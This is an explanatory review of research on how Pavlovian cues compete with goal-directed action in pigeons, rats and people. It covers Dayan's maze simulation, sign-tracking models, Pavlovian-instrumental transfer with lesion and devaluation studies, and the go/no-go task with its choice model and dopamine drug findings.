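A pigeon at a key has only two options, but most behavior involves a series of choices. Dayan and colleagues therefore put a simulated agent in an 8-by-12 grid with food just inside an n-shaped fence. The agent could move one square at a time in four directions, and it stayed in place if it hit the fence or the edge. Each step reduced the value of reaching the food by 10%, so the agent did best by taking the shortest route.

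They then turned on a light elsewhere in the maze that the agent was assumed to have learned to associate with food. The light gave the agent a Pavlovian urge to approach it, and ω set the strength of this urge relative to the agent's instrumental tendency to take the route to the food. With a small ω, the agent went to the food almost as if the light were off, while with a large ω it headed for the light from almost anywhere. At intermediate values, where the agent went depended on where it started.

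To map this, Dayan and colleagues calculated, for each starting square, the probability that the agent would reach the light before the food. They called the area where this was likely an "event horizon", after the boundary around a black hole. The area grew as ω increased.

A rough calculation with their settings shows why distance matters so much. The pull of either goal shrinks by 10% with each step of distance, so leaving aside the fence and the randomness of the agent's choices, the two pulls are equal when

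(1 − ω) × 0.9^(steps to food) = ω × 0.9^(steps to light)

At ω = 0.5, the nearer goal has the stronger pull. At ω = 0.6, the light has the stronger pull unless it is about four steps farther away than the food. At ω = 0.8, the margin is about 13 steps, which covers most of the grid.

An agent between the two goals doesn't always have to choose immediately, because some steps bring it closer to both. Its path can therefore bend before it turns towards either one. Dayan and colleagues compare this to a person whose walk to work shifts to pass a bakery. They also expect an agent that reaches the light to then set off for the food, so being captured by the light may delay the meal rather than prevent it. If the light were close to the food, approaching the light would even help the agent reach the food.

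### What the model assumes

The model shows how a known reflex can compete with a goal, but it cannot predict which reflex an animal has or explain why food makes a pigeon peck. Dayan and colleagues chose pecking as the Pavlovian action because pigeons peck, and they gave it a push of exactly V for simplicity. If they had chosen withholding, the same equations would have made the bird learn the omission schedule faster.

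The model also doesn't reproduce the decline of the Brelands' animals, which learned their tricks and then got worse at them. The simulated pigeon has no early period of success. The Pavlovian push is strongest relative to the instrumental advantage at the start, when every reward has raised V and Q_N together, and it weakens as pecks lower V. Dayan and colleagues suspect that the Brelands' animals got worse because planning gave way to habit, which they think resists Pavlovian responses less well, but they simulated only a habitual learner.

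The maze simulation has other limitations. The agent doesn't learn anything, because Dayan and colleagues supplied both the route to the food and the attraction to the light in advance. They also made the light and the food equally valuable. Unlike the urge that kept Köhler's dog at the wire, the simulated urge leads the agent around the fence to the light. A Pavlovian system that pulled the agent straight toward the light would sometimes leave it stuck at the fence, with neither the light nor the food.

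### A rival model of why animals differ

The 2006 model can represent different animals by giving them different weights, but it always favors the same response. Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (*Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, 2014) wanted to explain why sign-trackers go to a lever that signals food while goal-trackers go to the food cup, although both learn the signal equally well. In the experiments they modeled, the lever appeared for eight seconds, and then a food pellet dropped into the cup nearby.

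Their model is the one they later applied to pigeons, with one system that plans and another that values objects. Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, write the score of each action as

(1 − ω)A(action) + ωV(object)

A is the action's advantage according to the planning system, and V is the learned value of the object the action is directed at. Going to the lever gets a bonus from the lever's value, and going to the cup gets one from the cup's, so neither action has to be labeled as the reflex. The lever usually ends up with the higher value because it appears only when food is coming. The cup is there all the time, and its value drops whenever the rat checks it between trials and finds it empty.

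Lesaint and colleagues fitted the model separately to each group of rats and obtained weights (ω) of 0.499 for sign-trackers, 0.276 for an intermediate group and 0.048 for goal-trackers. The fitted learning rates also differed greatly, at 0.031 for sign-trackers and 0.895 for goal-trackers. But when they used the same values for every other setting across the groups, changing ω alone still reproduced the general pattern.

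These weights are not comparable with those in the 2006 model. A rat that visits the lever still gets its pellet after a slightly longer trip to the cup, so a modest pull is enough to change its behavior. When pecking cancels the food, the pull has to overcome a much larger loss. In their paper on pigeons, Lesaint and colleagues set ω at 0.9 for birds that kept pecking and 0.2 for birds that stopped. How strong a reflex must be to defeat the goal therefore depends on how much the animal loses by following it, so no single value of ω is the threshold in every task.

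### Evidence that separates the two models

Lesaint and colleagues extended the 2006 model to the rat task and found that it could also reproduce how often rats approached the lever and the cup, but the dopamine evidence counted against it. In sign-trackers, the dopamine burst that at first followed the food shifted to the lever during training, as a prediction error should. In goal-trackers, a burst continued at the food. The object-based model reproduces this difference because the cup keeps losing value between trials, so food in the cup is always somewhat better than expected.

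Experimenters also gave rats flupentixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, before each of seven training sessions. Neither group showed its usual response while on the drug. In the next session, without the drug, goal-trackers behaved almost like rats trained without it, while sign-trackers behaved like untrained rats. Lesaint and colleagues can explain this because their planning system learns without prediction errors. All the values in the extended 2006 model depend on prediction errors, so under that model the drug should have stopped both groups from learning.

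Their model did less well with injections into the core of the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in reward. In real rats, these injections reduced approaches to the lever and left approaches to the cup unchanged, but in the simulation, approaches to the cup increased. A softmax rule always selects an action, so suppressing one makes the others more likely, whereas a drugged rat may do less overall.

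The model also predicted that less time between trials would attract more rats to the cup, because each rat would have fewer chances to find it empty and the cup would keep more of its value. Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) varied the interval in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval* and found this effect. But Cinotti and colleagues point out that the effect comes entirely from the object-based system, so it is not strong evidence that a planning system is also at work.

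Another of Lee's results went against the model. With short intervals, the rats tended to visit the cup during the first four seconds and the lever during the last four. When Cinotti and colleagues gave the simulated rats a second choice while the lever was out, these rats did the reverse, moving to the cup as food delivery approached.

The object-based model has a clearer advantage with pigeons that can peck more than one key. If the 2006 model gave every peck the same push, it would correctly predict that pigeons peck a harmless key that lights up with the key that loses them food, because pecking the harmless key still earns food. But it would also predict that they peck a harmless key that stays lit all the time, and real pigeons ignored that key and pecked the one that lost them food. The object-based model can explain this because the constant light loses value between trials, as the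 rats' cup does.

Even so, this model needs its own assumption about which action gets a bonus. *Modelling animal conditioning with factored representations in dual-learning systems* (Lesaint, 2014) gives a bonus for pecking the key but none for standing at the key and withholding the peck, although both actions are directed at the key. Lesaint's reason is that people in go/no-go studies find acting easier than withholding. Without this rule, the key's value would favor pecking and withholding equally, and the conflict would disappear.

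People may differ in the same way as rats. Schad, Smolka and colleagues (2020) tracked the eye movements and scanned the brains of 129 men, and found evidence that sign-trackers learn from model-free prediction errors while goal-trackers rely on model-based learning. Heck (2025) writes only that the two types "might" use these different strategies.

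## How can a cue change actions it was never paired with?

Besides drawing an animal, or a person's gaze, towards itself, a cue can change how hard an animal works at an action it was never paired with. In 1943, the American psychologist William Estes trained rats to press a lever for food, took the lever away, and paired a tone with food. When he returned the lever and stopped delivering food, the rats pressed more while the tone was on. In 1948 he reported the same effect when he paired the tone with food before the lever training.

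Psychologists now call this effect Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, or PIT. A standard experiment has three stages. In one, a cue precedes an outcome regardless of what the animal does. In another, the animal acts to earn an outcome without the cue present. In the last, the cue appears occasionally while the animal is free to act, but its actions no longer produce the outcome.

This design isolates the cue's influence, which an ordinary instrumental procedure can't do. In a transfer experiment, the rat has never earned anything by pressing during the tone, so reward can't have taught it to press when it hears the tone. Experimenters withhold food during the test so the rat can't learn this then either. They also compare pressing during the tone with pressing without it, which removes the effects of hunger or a general readiness to press.

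### Cues for shock

Estes and B. F. Skinner had already reported the opposite effect, called conditioned suppression, in 1941. Rats pressing a lever for food slowed down during a tone that signaled shock, although the shock came whether or not they pressed.

This effect depends on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is important for learning about threats. In *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus*, Campese, Gonzaga and colleagues (2015) studied rats that licked for sugar solution and stopped when they heard a tone previously paired with foot shock. Damage to either the lateral or the central part of the amygdala weakened this suppression. So did damage to the lateral part on one side of the brain and the central part on the other, which disconnects the two. The rats were trained before surgery, so the damage can't have prevented them from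 learning about the tone, though it may have destroyed their memory of it.

A frightened rat freezes and can't lick while frozen, so freezing may explain some of the suppression. But a cue for shock can also increase activity. In *Lesions of lateral or central amygdala abolish aversive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in rats*, Campese, Kim and colleagues (2014) studied rats that had learned to avoid shock by moving between two compartments. A cue separately paired with shock increased this movement, and damage to the lateral or central amygdala abolished the increase. So a cue for shock can suppress an action that earns sugar and promote one that avoids harm.

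Huys and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in people, who moved a cursor towards a picture in one part of the task and away from a picture in another. Cues for reward promoted approach and inhibited withdrawal, while cues for loss did the reverse. If cues for reward just made people more active, they would have promoted both movements. So a cue's effect depends on the direction of the action as well as on whether the person acts at all. In go/no-go tasks, where people learn about cues and actions together, a related bias disrupts that learning.

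### Two levers, two foods and a third sound

A cue for food could make a rat press a lever more because it excites the rat, or because it brings a particular food to mind. Campese and Laurent (2023), in *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, call these two effects general and specific transfer. In general transfer, a cue for one reward invigorates actions that earn other rewards. In specific transfer, a cue for a particular outcome favors the action that earns that outcome over actions that earn others.

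A rat with two levers can show both kinds of transfer. Suppose pressing the left lever has earned it food pellets and pressing the right lever has earned it sugar solution. In separate sessions, a tone has signaled pellets, a noise has signaled sugar solution, and a clicker has signaled a third food that pressing neither lever earns. If both kinds of transfer occur, the rat's pressing should change as follows.

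| Sound | Food it signals | Left lever (pellets) | Right lever (sugar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Pellets | More pressing | Little change |
| Noise | Sugar solution | Little change | More pressing |
| Clicker | A third food | More pressing | More pressing |

The clicker can't favor either lever by bringing its food to mind, so its effect is general, while the difference between the tone and the noise is specific. Oddly, the noise barely increases pressing of the left lever, even though it signals food just as the clicker does. Corbit and Balleine (2005), who introduced this version of the experiment, suggest in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions* that bringing a food to mind retrieves the action that earns it and inhibits other actions.

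People show both effects too, including with threats. *Pavlovian to instrumental transfer of control over fight or flight decisions* (2025) describes a study by Lewis and colleagues in which participants learned to fend off goblins, ogres and trolls with different keys. They then learned which visual cue signaled each monster, including one they had never fought. In the test, when no monsters attacked, a cue for a familiar monster increased presses of the key that had fended it off, and a cue for the new monster increased pressing in general. In *Triggering Avoidance* (2017), which also used unpleasant outcomes, specific transfer changed which response people chose but not its force, while general transfer changed the force but not the choice.

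### Evidence from brain damage

If general and specific transfer were stronger and weaker forms of one process, damage that removed one should at least weaken the other. Earlier studies seemed to disagree about which part of the amygdala transfer depends on. Hall and colleagues, in *Involvement of the central nucleus of the amygdala* (2001), found that damage to the central nucleus abolished transfer but damage to the neighboring basolateral amygdala did not. Another group had found that basolateral damage did abolish it. Corbit and Balleine noticed that Hall's study had used one lever and one cue, so general excitement could have produced the whole effect, while the other study had used two actions with different rewards.

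They therefore measured both forms in the same rats. Some rats had damage to the basolateral amygdala, some had damage to the central nucleus, and some had surgery without damage. After exclusions, each group had 10 to 12 rats. The rats learned to press two levers for two foods and then had ten sessions with the three sounds. Each sound lasted two minutes, during which its food arrived about every 30 seconds. In the test, the rats had one lever at a time and received no food.

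Rats with no brain damage showed both kinds of transfer. Those with basolateral damage pressed more during the sound for the third food, but the other two sounds did not make them favor the matching lever. Rats with damage to the central nucleus still favored the matching lever during those two sounds, but did not press more during the sound for the third food. All groups had learned to press the levers and, when they heard the sounds, to go to the food dispenser. They also pressed at similar rates when no sound was on, so the damage had not made the rats generally slow or forgetful.

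The groups were small, and the rats with central nucleus damage still showed specific transfer, though somewhat less than the undamaged rats. Corbit and Balleine report a p-value of less than 0.38 for the loss of general transfer, which is probably a misprint, since they describe the difference as significant.

They found a similar split in the nucleus accumbens, the reward region from the last section. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that damage to the accumbens core abolishes general transfer, while damage to the surrounding shell abolishes specific transfer. The rats in the same studies also took the devaluation test for goal-directed action.

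| Damaged area | Specific transfer | General transfer | Pressing less for a devalued food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Central nucleus of the amygdala | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Accumbens shell | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Accumbens core | Kept | Lost | Lost |

The last column matches neither form of transfer. A rat with a damaged shell can still choose the lever that earns the food it wants, but a cue for that food no longer guides its choice. A rat with a damaged core can still use the cue but has trouble choosing the lever that earns the food it wants. So in rats, specific transfer seems to need something that ordinary goal-directed choice does not. According to *The influence of nucleus accumbens shell D1 and D2 neurons* (2025), rats don't need the shell to learn which food goes with each cue or each action, and it appears to matter only when they have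 to combine the two kinds of knowledge.

Rats with basolateral damage could still tell the foods apart. In another of Corbit and Balleine's experiments, these rats filled up on one food and then ate less of it than of a different food, but they still pressed both levers at similar rates.

### When the outcome is no longer wanted

Holland (2004) found that lowering the value of a food left specific transfer intact, as Rescorla had found in 1994. If a cue for pellets worked by making a rat want pellets, it should have stopped working once the rat no longer wanted them. Corbit and Balleine conclude that specific transfer may depend on the information a cue carries about the food, not on its power to motivate. However, *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* (2022) reports the opposite result in rats that had eaten their fill of one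 food.

Holland's result is surprising given that the salt-deprived rats changed their response to the salt lever as soon as their need for salt changed. The results may differ because those rats were responding directly to the cue, whereas in specific transfer the cue influences which of two learned actions a rat performs.

People can also keep working for food they have had enough of. In *Working for food you don't desire* (2014), Watson, Wiers and colleagues let participants eat one of two snacks until they no longer wanted it. With no cue present, participants favored the other snack. But a cue for either snack shifted their choices towards that snack, and the shift was about as large for the unwanted snack as for the other.

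Hogarth (2012) found the same with smokers, who could press one key for tobacco and another for chocolate. Some took nicotine as a nasal spray before the test, and others ate chocolate until they were full. Both treatments changed what the smokers chose overall, but neither changed how much pictures of tobacco and chocolate affected their choices.

### An automatic link or a guess about what will pay?

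Many psychologists took these results as evidence that a cue automatically brings an outcome to mind, and that this thought automatically triggers the action that has produced the outcome. On this account, the response depends on which outcome comes to mind but not on its current value, so a picture of popcorn makes even someone who is sick of popcorn more likely to press the popcorn key.

Tina Seabrooke, Lee Hogarth, Chris Mitchell and their colleagues propose that people infer from the cue which key is likely to work. Someone who sees a picture of popcorn may suppose that popcorn is now available, and so expect the popcorn key to deliver it. The person then weighs how likely each key is to work against how much its outcome is worth. Suppose, for example, that unwanted popcorn is worth 0.2 and chips are worth 1. If the picture makes the person 90% sure that the popcorn key will work and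 only 10% sure of the chips key, the popcorn key has an expected value of 0.18 and the chips key 0.10. Pressing the popcorn key would then be a sensible choice based on a mistaken belief.

This explanation works only if the unwanted food is still worth something. If it is worse than nothing, being more certain of getting it should make a person less willing to press. Seabrooke, Le Pelley and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of a goal-directed process in human Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, therefore made one food disgusting. They had 60 students earn points towards potato chips and popcorn, then let them taste both after coating one in a paste of ground cloves and olive oil. They told the students they would have to eat everything they won, although nobody did.

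The 50 students who remembered which key earned which snack rated the coated snack far lower. Its picture still shifted their choices towards it by about 13 percentage points compared with a gray rectangle, while the picture of the good snack shifted choices towards that snack by about 19 points. The two shifts did not differ statistically significantly, and this lack of a difference is the usual evidence for an automatic link.

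Seabrooke and colleagues think the comparison is misleading. The midpoints of their published confidence intervals imply that students chose the good snack on about 74% of trials with the gray rectangle, 93% with its own picture and 61% with the picture of the coated snack. The good snack's picture therefore raised choices of that snack by 19 points out of a possible 26, while the coated snack's picture raised choices of the coated snack by 13 points out of a possible 74. A ceiling could have hidden a real difference between the two effects. Still, students who expected to eat the clove-flavored chips had no reason to choose them more often. The inference account can explain the increase only if some students didn't expect to eat them, or didn't mind much.

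A second experiment avoided this ceiling effect. Each key earned two snacks, and the experimenters spoiled one of each pair, so neither key was better overall. In the test, students saw two pictures at once, one of a good snack earned by one key and one of a spoiled snack earned by the other. The 26 students in the analysis chose the key for the good snack on about 87% of trials. If the link between picture and key did not depend on the snack's value, they should have chosen both keys equally often.

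In the third experiment, the two accounts predicted opposite results. Both keys earned cashews, but one also earned potato chips and the other also earned popcorn. The experimenters then spoiled the chips and popcorn. When a student saw pictures of cashews and chips, a value-blind link should have favored the chips key, which was associated with both pictures. Someone weighing the consequences would press the other key, which also earned cashews but never chips. On about 75% of trials, the students pressed the key that avoided the spoiled snack in the picture.

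Watson and colleagues objected in 2018 that showing two pictures together might have prompted deliberate reasoning that people don't use in ordinary transfer tests. Seabrooke, Hogarth and colleagues responded in *Goal-directed control in Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* with an experiment on 40 students that kept the keys balanced but showed only one cue at a time. Colored rectangles signaled the four snacks, and students could press as often as they liked for six seconds. When the color signaled a good snack, students favored the matching key. When it signaled a spoiled snack, they favored neither key and pressed less overall than when no color was on.

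This is good evidence against a link that carries no information about value, but it doesn't show that people reason their way to every response. Seabrooke and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that another kind of link could explain their second and third experiments. In that model, the thought of an outcome prompts an action, and a separate system strengthens or inhibits the action depending on the outcome's current value.

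Other findings fit inference better. *Extinction of cue-evoked drug-seeking relies on degrading hierarchical instrumental expectancies* (2014) describes an experiment where one group learned that pressing a key for beer would not earn any while a beer cue was present. The cue came to suppress that response and, in a later test, a new response for beer. The cue presumably still brought beer to mind, so a simple link should have promoted the new response. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) cites studies in which instructions alone reversed the direction of specific transfer, but only when people had enough attention to spare.

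People who can't say which cue goes with which outcome rarely show specific transfer. They may not have learned the association in any form, so this is limited evidence that specific transfer depends on inference.

### Recent evidence

*Motivational control of habits* reports a new experiment that tested 41 people in a brain scanner, with the design and analysis registered in advance. Participants played stockbrokers and learned which shapes, standing for companies, went with each of three invented currencies, and which button earned each currency. After a first transfer test and some retraining, they learned that one currency could no longer be exchanged for euros. Seeing the shape associated with that currency then no longer led them to favor the button that earned it.

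The researchers had expected people to manage this by holding back an automatic tendency. They predicted more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region thought to determine when such control is worth the effort, but activity there fell. The behavior supports the view that specific transfer is sensitive to value, but the scans don't support the proposed mechanism.

Differences in how strongly the outcome is devalued may explain some of the disagreement. A currency can become worthless all at once, whereas a person full of chocolate may still like it a little. In an earlier experiment by Eder and Dignath, people stopped responding to a cue for bad-tasting lemonade when they had to drink their winnings as part of the experiment, but not when they could take them away in bottles. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had a similar problem in their study of habits.

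But even a clear loss of value doesn't always eliminate the effect. Schmid, Schaar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring cue-elicited responding in the context of gaming and online shopping*, cite two recent studies in which devaluation reduced specific transfer without eliminating it, and they interpret some of the responding as habit-like. In *Triggering Avoidance*, devaluing the unpleasant outcomes did not reduce specific transfer at all.

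*Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT)* (2025) found that people who showed more specific transfer also tended to adjust more when an outcome lost its value, with a correlation of 0.32. That fits the idea that both depend on goal-directed control. But the two measures share only about 10% of their variation, and people who paid closer attention during training would probably do better on both.

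The human evidence now favors some role for current value, at least when the loss of value is large and both actions start out equally attractive. This conclusion is harder to extend to rats. Rescorla's rats also had balanced choices, but showed no preference for the action whose food was still good. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that his devaluation may have been incomplete, because he checked only that the rats left some of the food. But the lesion results also suggest that specific transfer in rats is at least partly separate from goal-directed choice. Seabrooke and colleagues propose running their third experiment with rats, because a value-blind link and a goal-directed choice predict opposite results.

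### What does following the cue cost?

In most transfer experiments, the animal or person loses very little by following the cue, though these experiments are often cited as evidence of misbehavior. A rat that presses more during a tone in a test without food wastes some effort, but it would have earned nothing by pressing less. Under an omission schedule, by contrast, the animal loses rewards by responding.

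Schmid and colleagues' task shows how a response can become disadvantageous within a single session. Participants press one key to win gaming points and another to win shopping points. Before devaluation, half of the trials award points whichever key they press, regardless of the picture on the screen. Someone who always presses the gaming key after a gaming picture therefore wins as many points as someone who ignores the pictures. Halfway through, gamers learn that they have reached the maximum number of gaming points and can't win any more. From then on, every press of the gaming key wastes a trial on which they could have won shopping points. Only these later presses would count as misbehavior, and only if the person still wanted shopping points.

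Specific transfer is also an awkward example of a Pavlovian response. Evolution can't have prepared a rat to press the left lever, or a student to press a particular key, at the thought of a certain food. The cue may influence the choice, but the rat or student learned the action for its consequences. General transfer is closer to the approach and withdrawal of earlier sections, because the prospect of any reward increases activity. Dopamine seems to contribute to this, and Guitart-Masip and colleagues report that increasing it in the nucleus accumbens makes reward cues invigorate action more.

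Conditioned suppression is the clearest case in which a cue's effect on other actions is harmful. A rat that stops pressing for food during a tone can lose food and gains no protection, since the shock comes anyway. The same tendency can be useful when holding back does prevent harm. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a version of it into simulated agents in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*.

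## Why do people find it hard to hold back for a reward and to act to avoid a loss?

In a go/no-go task, unlike in a transfer experiment, the same picture signals a possible gain or loss and requires the person either to press a key or not to press it, so a Pavlovian response can cost them money. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) gave 47 adults a version of this task that many researchers have since adopted.

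### Four pictures to learn

Each trial began with one of four abstract pictures. A circle then appeared on the left or right of the screen, and the participant could press a key to show which side it was on ("go") or do nothing ("no-go"). With two of the pictures, participants could win £1 or nothing. With the other two, they could lose £1 or nothing. In each pair, the correct response was to press a key for one picture and do nothing for the other. The four conditions were therefore go to win, go to avoid losing, no-go to win, and no-go to avoid losing.

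Participants had 60 trials with each picture to learn which choice was right. The right choice led to the better outcome on 80% of trials, and the wrong choice on 20%. Participants knew that either choice could be right and that the feedback would sometimes be misleading.

Participants learned to press more successfully when they could win, and to hold back more successfully when they could lose. A purely instrumental learner would do about equally well in all four conditions. Richter, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2014), in *Valenced action/inhibition learning in humans is modulated by a genetic variant*, ran the same task for 50 euro cents a trial with groups of 87 and 95 people. The average percentages of correct choices were as follows.

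| Condition | Group of 87 | Group of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to win | 91% | 95% |
| Go to avoid losing | 82% | 87% |
| No-go to win | 66% | 73% |
| No-go to avoid losing | 81% | 86% |

The no-go to win condition had the lowest average score and by far the widest spread, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, compared with 10 to 16 in the other conditions. In their 2014 review, Guitart-Masip and colleagues note that some people score well below chance in this condition, meaning they mostly press when they see a picture that signals a reward for not pressing. They compare this to an omission schedule. Only 26 of the 47 people in the 2012 study learned all four conditions, by a standard that included at least 80% correct in the second half.

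The bias costs the average person a modest amount. Someone who is right on 66% of trials wins on about 60%, while someone who is right on 91% wins on about 75%. Over 60 trials, the average person in Richter's first group therefore won about nine fewer rewards, or €4.50 less, from the no-go picture than from the go picture.

People can hold back for a reward once they know they should. With careful instructions and plenty of practice, they choose correctly on more than 95% of trials in this kind of task, according to the 2014 review. Even then, they press more slowly when trying to avoid a loss.

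### The choice model

Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted a model in which three things influence each choice: what the person has learned about the two actions, a general readiness to press, and a Pavlovian push that depends on the picture's value. The weights of the two actions are

W(go) = Q(go) + b + πV

W(no-go) = Q(no-go)

The go bias, b, is the same for every picture, and π (pi) sets the strength of the Pavlovian push. V is positive for a picture that signals a gain, so the push favors pressing, and negative for one that signals a loss, so the push favors holding back. Raising π, unlike raising ω in the pigeon model, does not reduce the influence of the instrumental values.

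The probability of pressing is σ(W(go) − W(no-go)), where σ is the logistic function from the pigeon model. The full model also includes a small share of random choices, which the example below leaves out. Q and V follow the learning rules given earlier, except that the model multiplies each outcome, r, by a number ρ (rho) for how much the outcome matters to the person. The value of r is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for neither.

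Suppose ρ is 2, b is 0.5 and π is 0.5, and a person has tried both actions equally often with every picture and learned what each is worth. With a win picture, the right action is worth 1.6, because it wins 80% of the time, and the wrong action is worth 0.4. With a loss picture, the right action is worth −0.4 and the wrong one −1.6. V is then 1 for win pictures and −1 for loss pictures. The model gives these results for the next trial with each picture.

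| Condition | Q(go) − Q(no-go) | Go bias b | Pavlovian push πV | Total | Chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to win | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Go to avoid losing | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 77% |
| No-go to win | −1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 55% |
| No-go to avoid losing | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 77% |

Without either bias, this person would be right 77% of the time in every condition. In this example, holding back for a reward is much harder than acting to avoid a loss because the go bias and the Pavlovian bias both push toward pressing with a win picture but oppose each other with a loss picture. In Richter's groups, too, people did almost equally well in the two loss conditions.

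The Pavlovian push also changes as the person improves. If the person in the example starts choosing correctly on 80% of trials, V rises to 1.36 for the win pictures, and the push towards pressing grows from 0.5 to 0.68. For the loss pictures, V moves from −1 to −0.64, and the push towards holding back shrinks from 0.5 to 0.32. So learning to avoid losses weakens the urge to hold back. Learning to hold back for a reward strengthens the urge to press, much as meals restored the simulated pigeon's urge to peck.

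In this model, a person can end up below chance in two ways. First, strong biases can outweigh correct knowledge. If b and π were both 1.5 in the example, the person would press at the no-go to win picture on 86% of trials despite knowing that waiting is the better choice. Second, the person may never learn that waiting is better. Guitart-Masip and colleagues suggest that someone whose early press happens to win may keep pressing and rarely try anything else. Choices alone don't easily distinguish these cases, and an experimenter could learn more by asking participants at the end which response was best for each picture.

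Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared this model with simpler ones. A model with only learned action values and random errors did not reproduce people's tendency to press from the start. Adding a go bias still did not explain the difference between gains and losses, and neither did allowing people to weigh gains and losses differently. The model with the Pavlovian term fitted best after a penalty for its extra complexity, and it predicted the choices of 43 of the 47 people better than chance.

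### A bias in responding or a bias in learning?

The Pavlovian term assumes that the picture itself prompts a press. But people might also press more at win pictures because rewards are better at teaching them to press than to wait. Both explanations predict more pressing in the 2012 task, because the circle determined which key to press, so there was only one kind of "go" to learn.

In *Catecholaminergic challenge uncovers distinct Pavlovian and instrumental mechanisms of motivated (in)action*, Swart, Froböse and colleagues (2017) separated the two mechanisms by giving 106 people a choice of two keys. Some cues called for the left key, some for the right key and some for neither. If a win cue simply makes people more active, they should press both the correct and the incorrect key more often. If people learn better from rewarded presses, presses of the key that earned the reward should increase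 most.

Swart and colleagues found evidence for both. A colored border showed from the start whether a cue was for winning or for avoiding a loss, and people pressed a key more often for win cues on the first trial, before they could have learned which response was correct. They also pressed both the correct and incorrect keys more often for win cues than for loss cues. These results suggest a bias in responding.

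The evidence for a bias in learning comes from how quickly people updated the value they gave each action. In the best-fitting model, the typical learning rate was 0.034 after a rewarded press and 0.008 after a punished failure to press, compared with 0.021 otherwise. So people readily credited a press with a reward but were slow to blame inaction for a loss, which makes it harder to learn to act to avoid one.

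Part of what earlier studies counted as a Pavlovian response may therefore have been biased learning. The typical estimate of π was 0.47 when Swart and colleagues left the learning bias out of their model, and 0.12 when they included it. For more than a quarter of participants, π was below zero once the model accounted for their learning, which means that win cues made them slightly less inclined to press. The learning bias is not a Pavlovian response in the sense used here, because it changes what people learn from an outcome, not how they react to a cue.

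Later studies have not settled how much each bias contributes. In a study of 93 adolescents and adults by Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues (2024), *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood*, the best-fitting model included a response bias but no learning bias. But the model also allowed for differences between people in how strongly they responded to good and bad feedback, which may have accounted for some of the behavior a learning bias would explain.

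### Dopamine and the drug studies

Swart and colleagues tested everyone twice, once on a placebo and once on methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that keeps dopamine and noradrenaline active for longer. Since dopamine helps cues for reward prompt action, they expected the drug to strengthen the response bias. They also expected it to make learning less precise, so that a rewarded press of one key would encourage presses of the other too.

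Across the whole group, methylphenidate did not significantly change the bias, but it increased the bias in people with a large working memory span and reduced it in people with a small one. Earlier studies had linked this span to how much dopamine the brain produces. The correlation between memory span and the drug's effect was weak (0.21) and came mainly from presses of the wrong key. The best model explained it through both expected effects, a change in the response bias and a spread of credit to the key the person had not pressed.

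Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013) tested levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and the antidepressant citalopram in *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*. Levodopa reduced the difference between the two go conditions and between the two no-go conditions, so people's choices depended less on whether they faced a gain or a loss. This was surprising because levodopa should have increased these differences if dopamine only strengthened the link between reward and action. The usual explanation is that dopamine also supports working memory and other functions that help people learn the task.

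Richter and colleagues compared carriers of a common genetic variant that researchers have linked to fewer dopamine D2 receptors with non-carriers. In the no-go to win condition, where participants had to hold back to win a reward, carriers improved by 8 percentage points from the first half of the task to the second, while non-carriers improved by 22. In a second sample, the figures were 15 and 25. The statistical evidence for the difference was modest in both samples.

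Serotonin may matter more for responses to punishment. In experiments described in the 2014 review, the threat of punishment slowed presses, and lowering serotonin removed that slowing but had no other significant effect.

### Immediate and delayed rewards

Dayan and colleagues proposed that impatience could come from a Pavlovian approach response, as with the dieter and the cream bun. In *Pavlovian impatience* (2024), Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues tested the stronger idea that an immediate reward prompts more approach than a delayed one of equal appeal. They first measured how much money today each participant found as attractive as €28 in 120 days, which averaged about €13. In the go/no-go task that followed, two cues offered the immediate amount and two offered the delayed €28.

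The 184 people in the analysis pressed on an estimated 60% of trials for the immediate reward and 52% for the delayed one. A difference in value is unlikely to explain this, since each person had found the two rewards equally attractive. Participants became slightly more patient over the session, but that should have made the delayed reward more attractive and reduced the effect.

But Burghoorn and colleagues found no effect on the speed of pressing. When they analyzed the two kinds of trial separately, the difference was statistically significant only when people should have held back. Individuals also varied a lot, and some pressed more for the delayed reward. In an earlier transfer experiment, the same team found no sign that cues for immediate rewards increased pressing more than cues for delayed ones. Immediacy probably adds to a reward's pull, but the effect is small and depends on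 the task.

### Threat, faces and mood

Fear of something unrelated to the task can strengthen the bias. Mkrtchian, Roiser and Robinson (2017), in *Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition*, told 62 people which responses were best, so they didn't have to learn this from feedback. In some blocks, participants might receive an electric shock at any moment, whatever they did. When pressing was the better response and mistakes lost them points, the threat made them more likely to hold back. It did not change the effect of rewards. In a separate task without rewards or punishments, the threat also made people better at withholding a response and slower to press.

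Faces might have similar effects, since happy faces tend to encourage approach and angry faces withdrawal. In *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning*, Vahedi, Mundorf and colleagues (2024) replaced the abstract pictures with photographs of faces and analyzed data from 121 people in three groups. In one group, happy faces called for a press and angry faces for holding back, while a second group had the reverse and a third saw only neutral faces. They reported that the emotional faces reduced Pavlovian interference.

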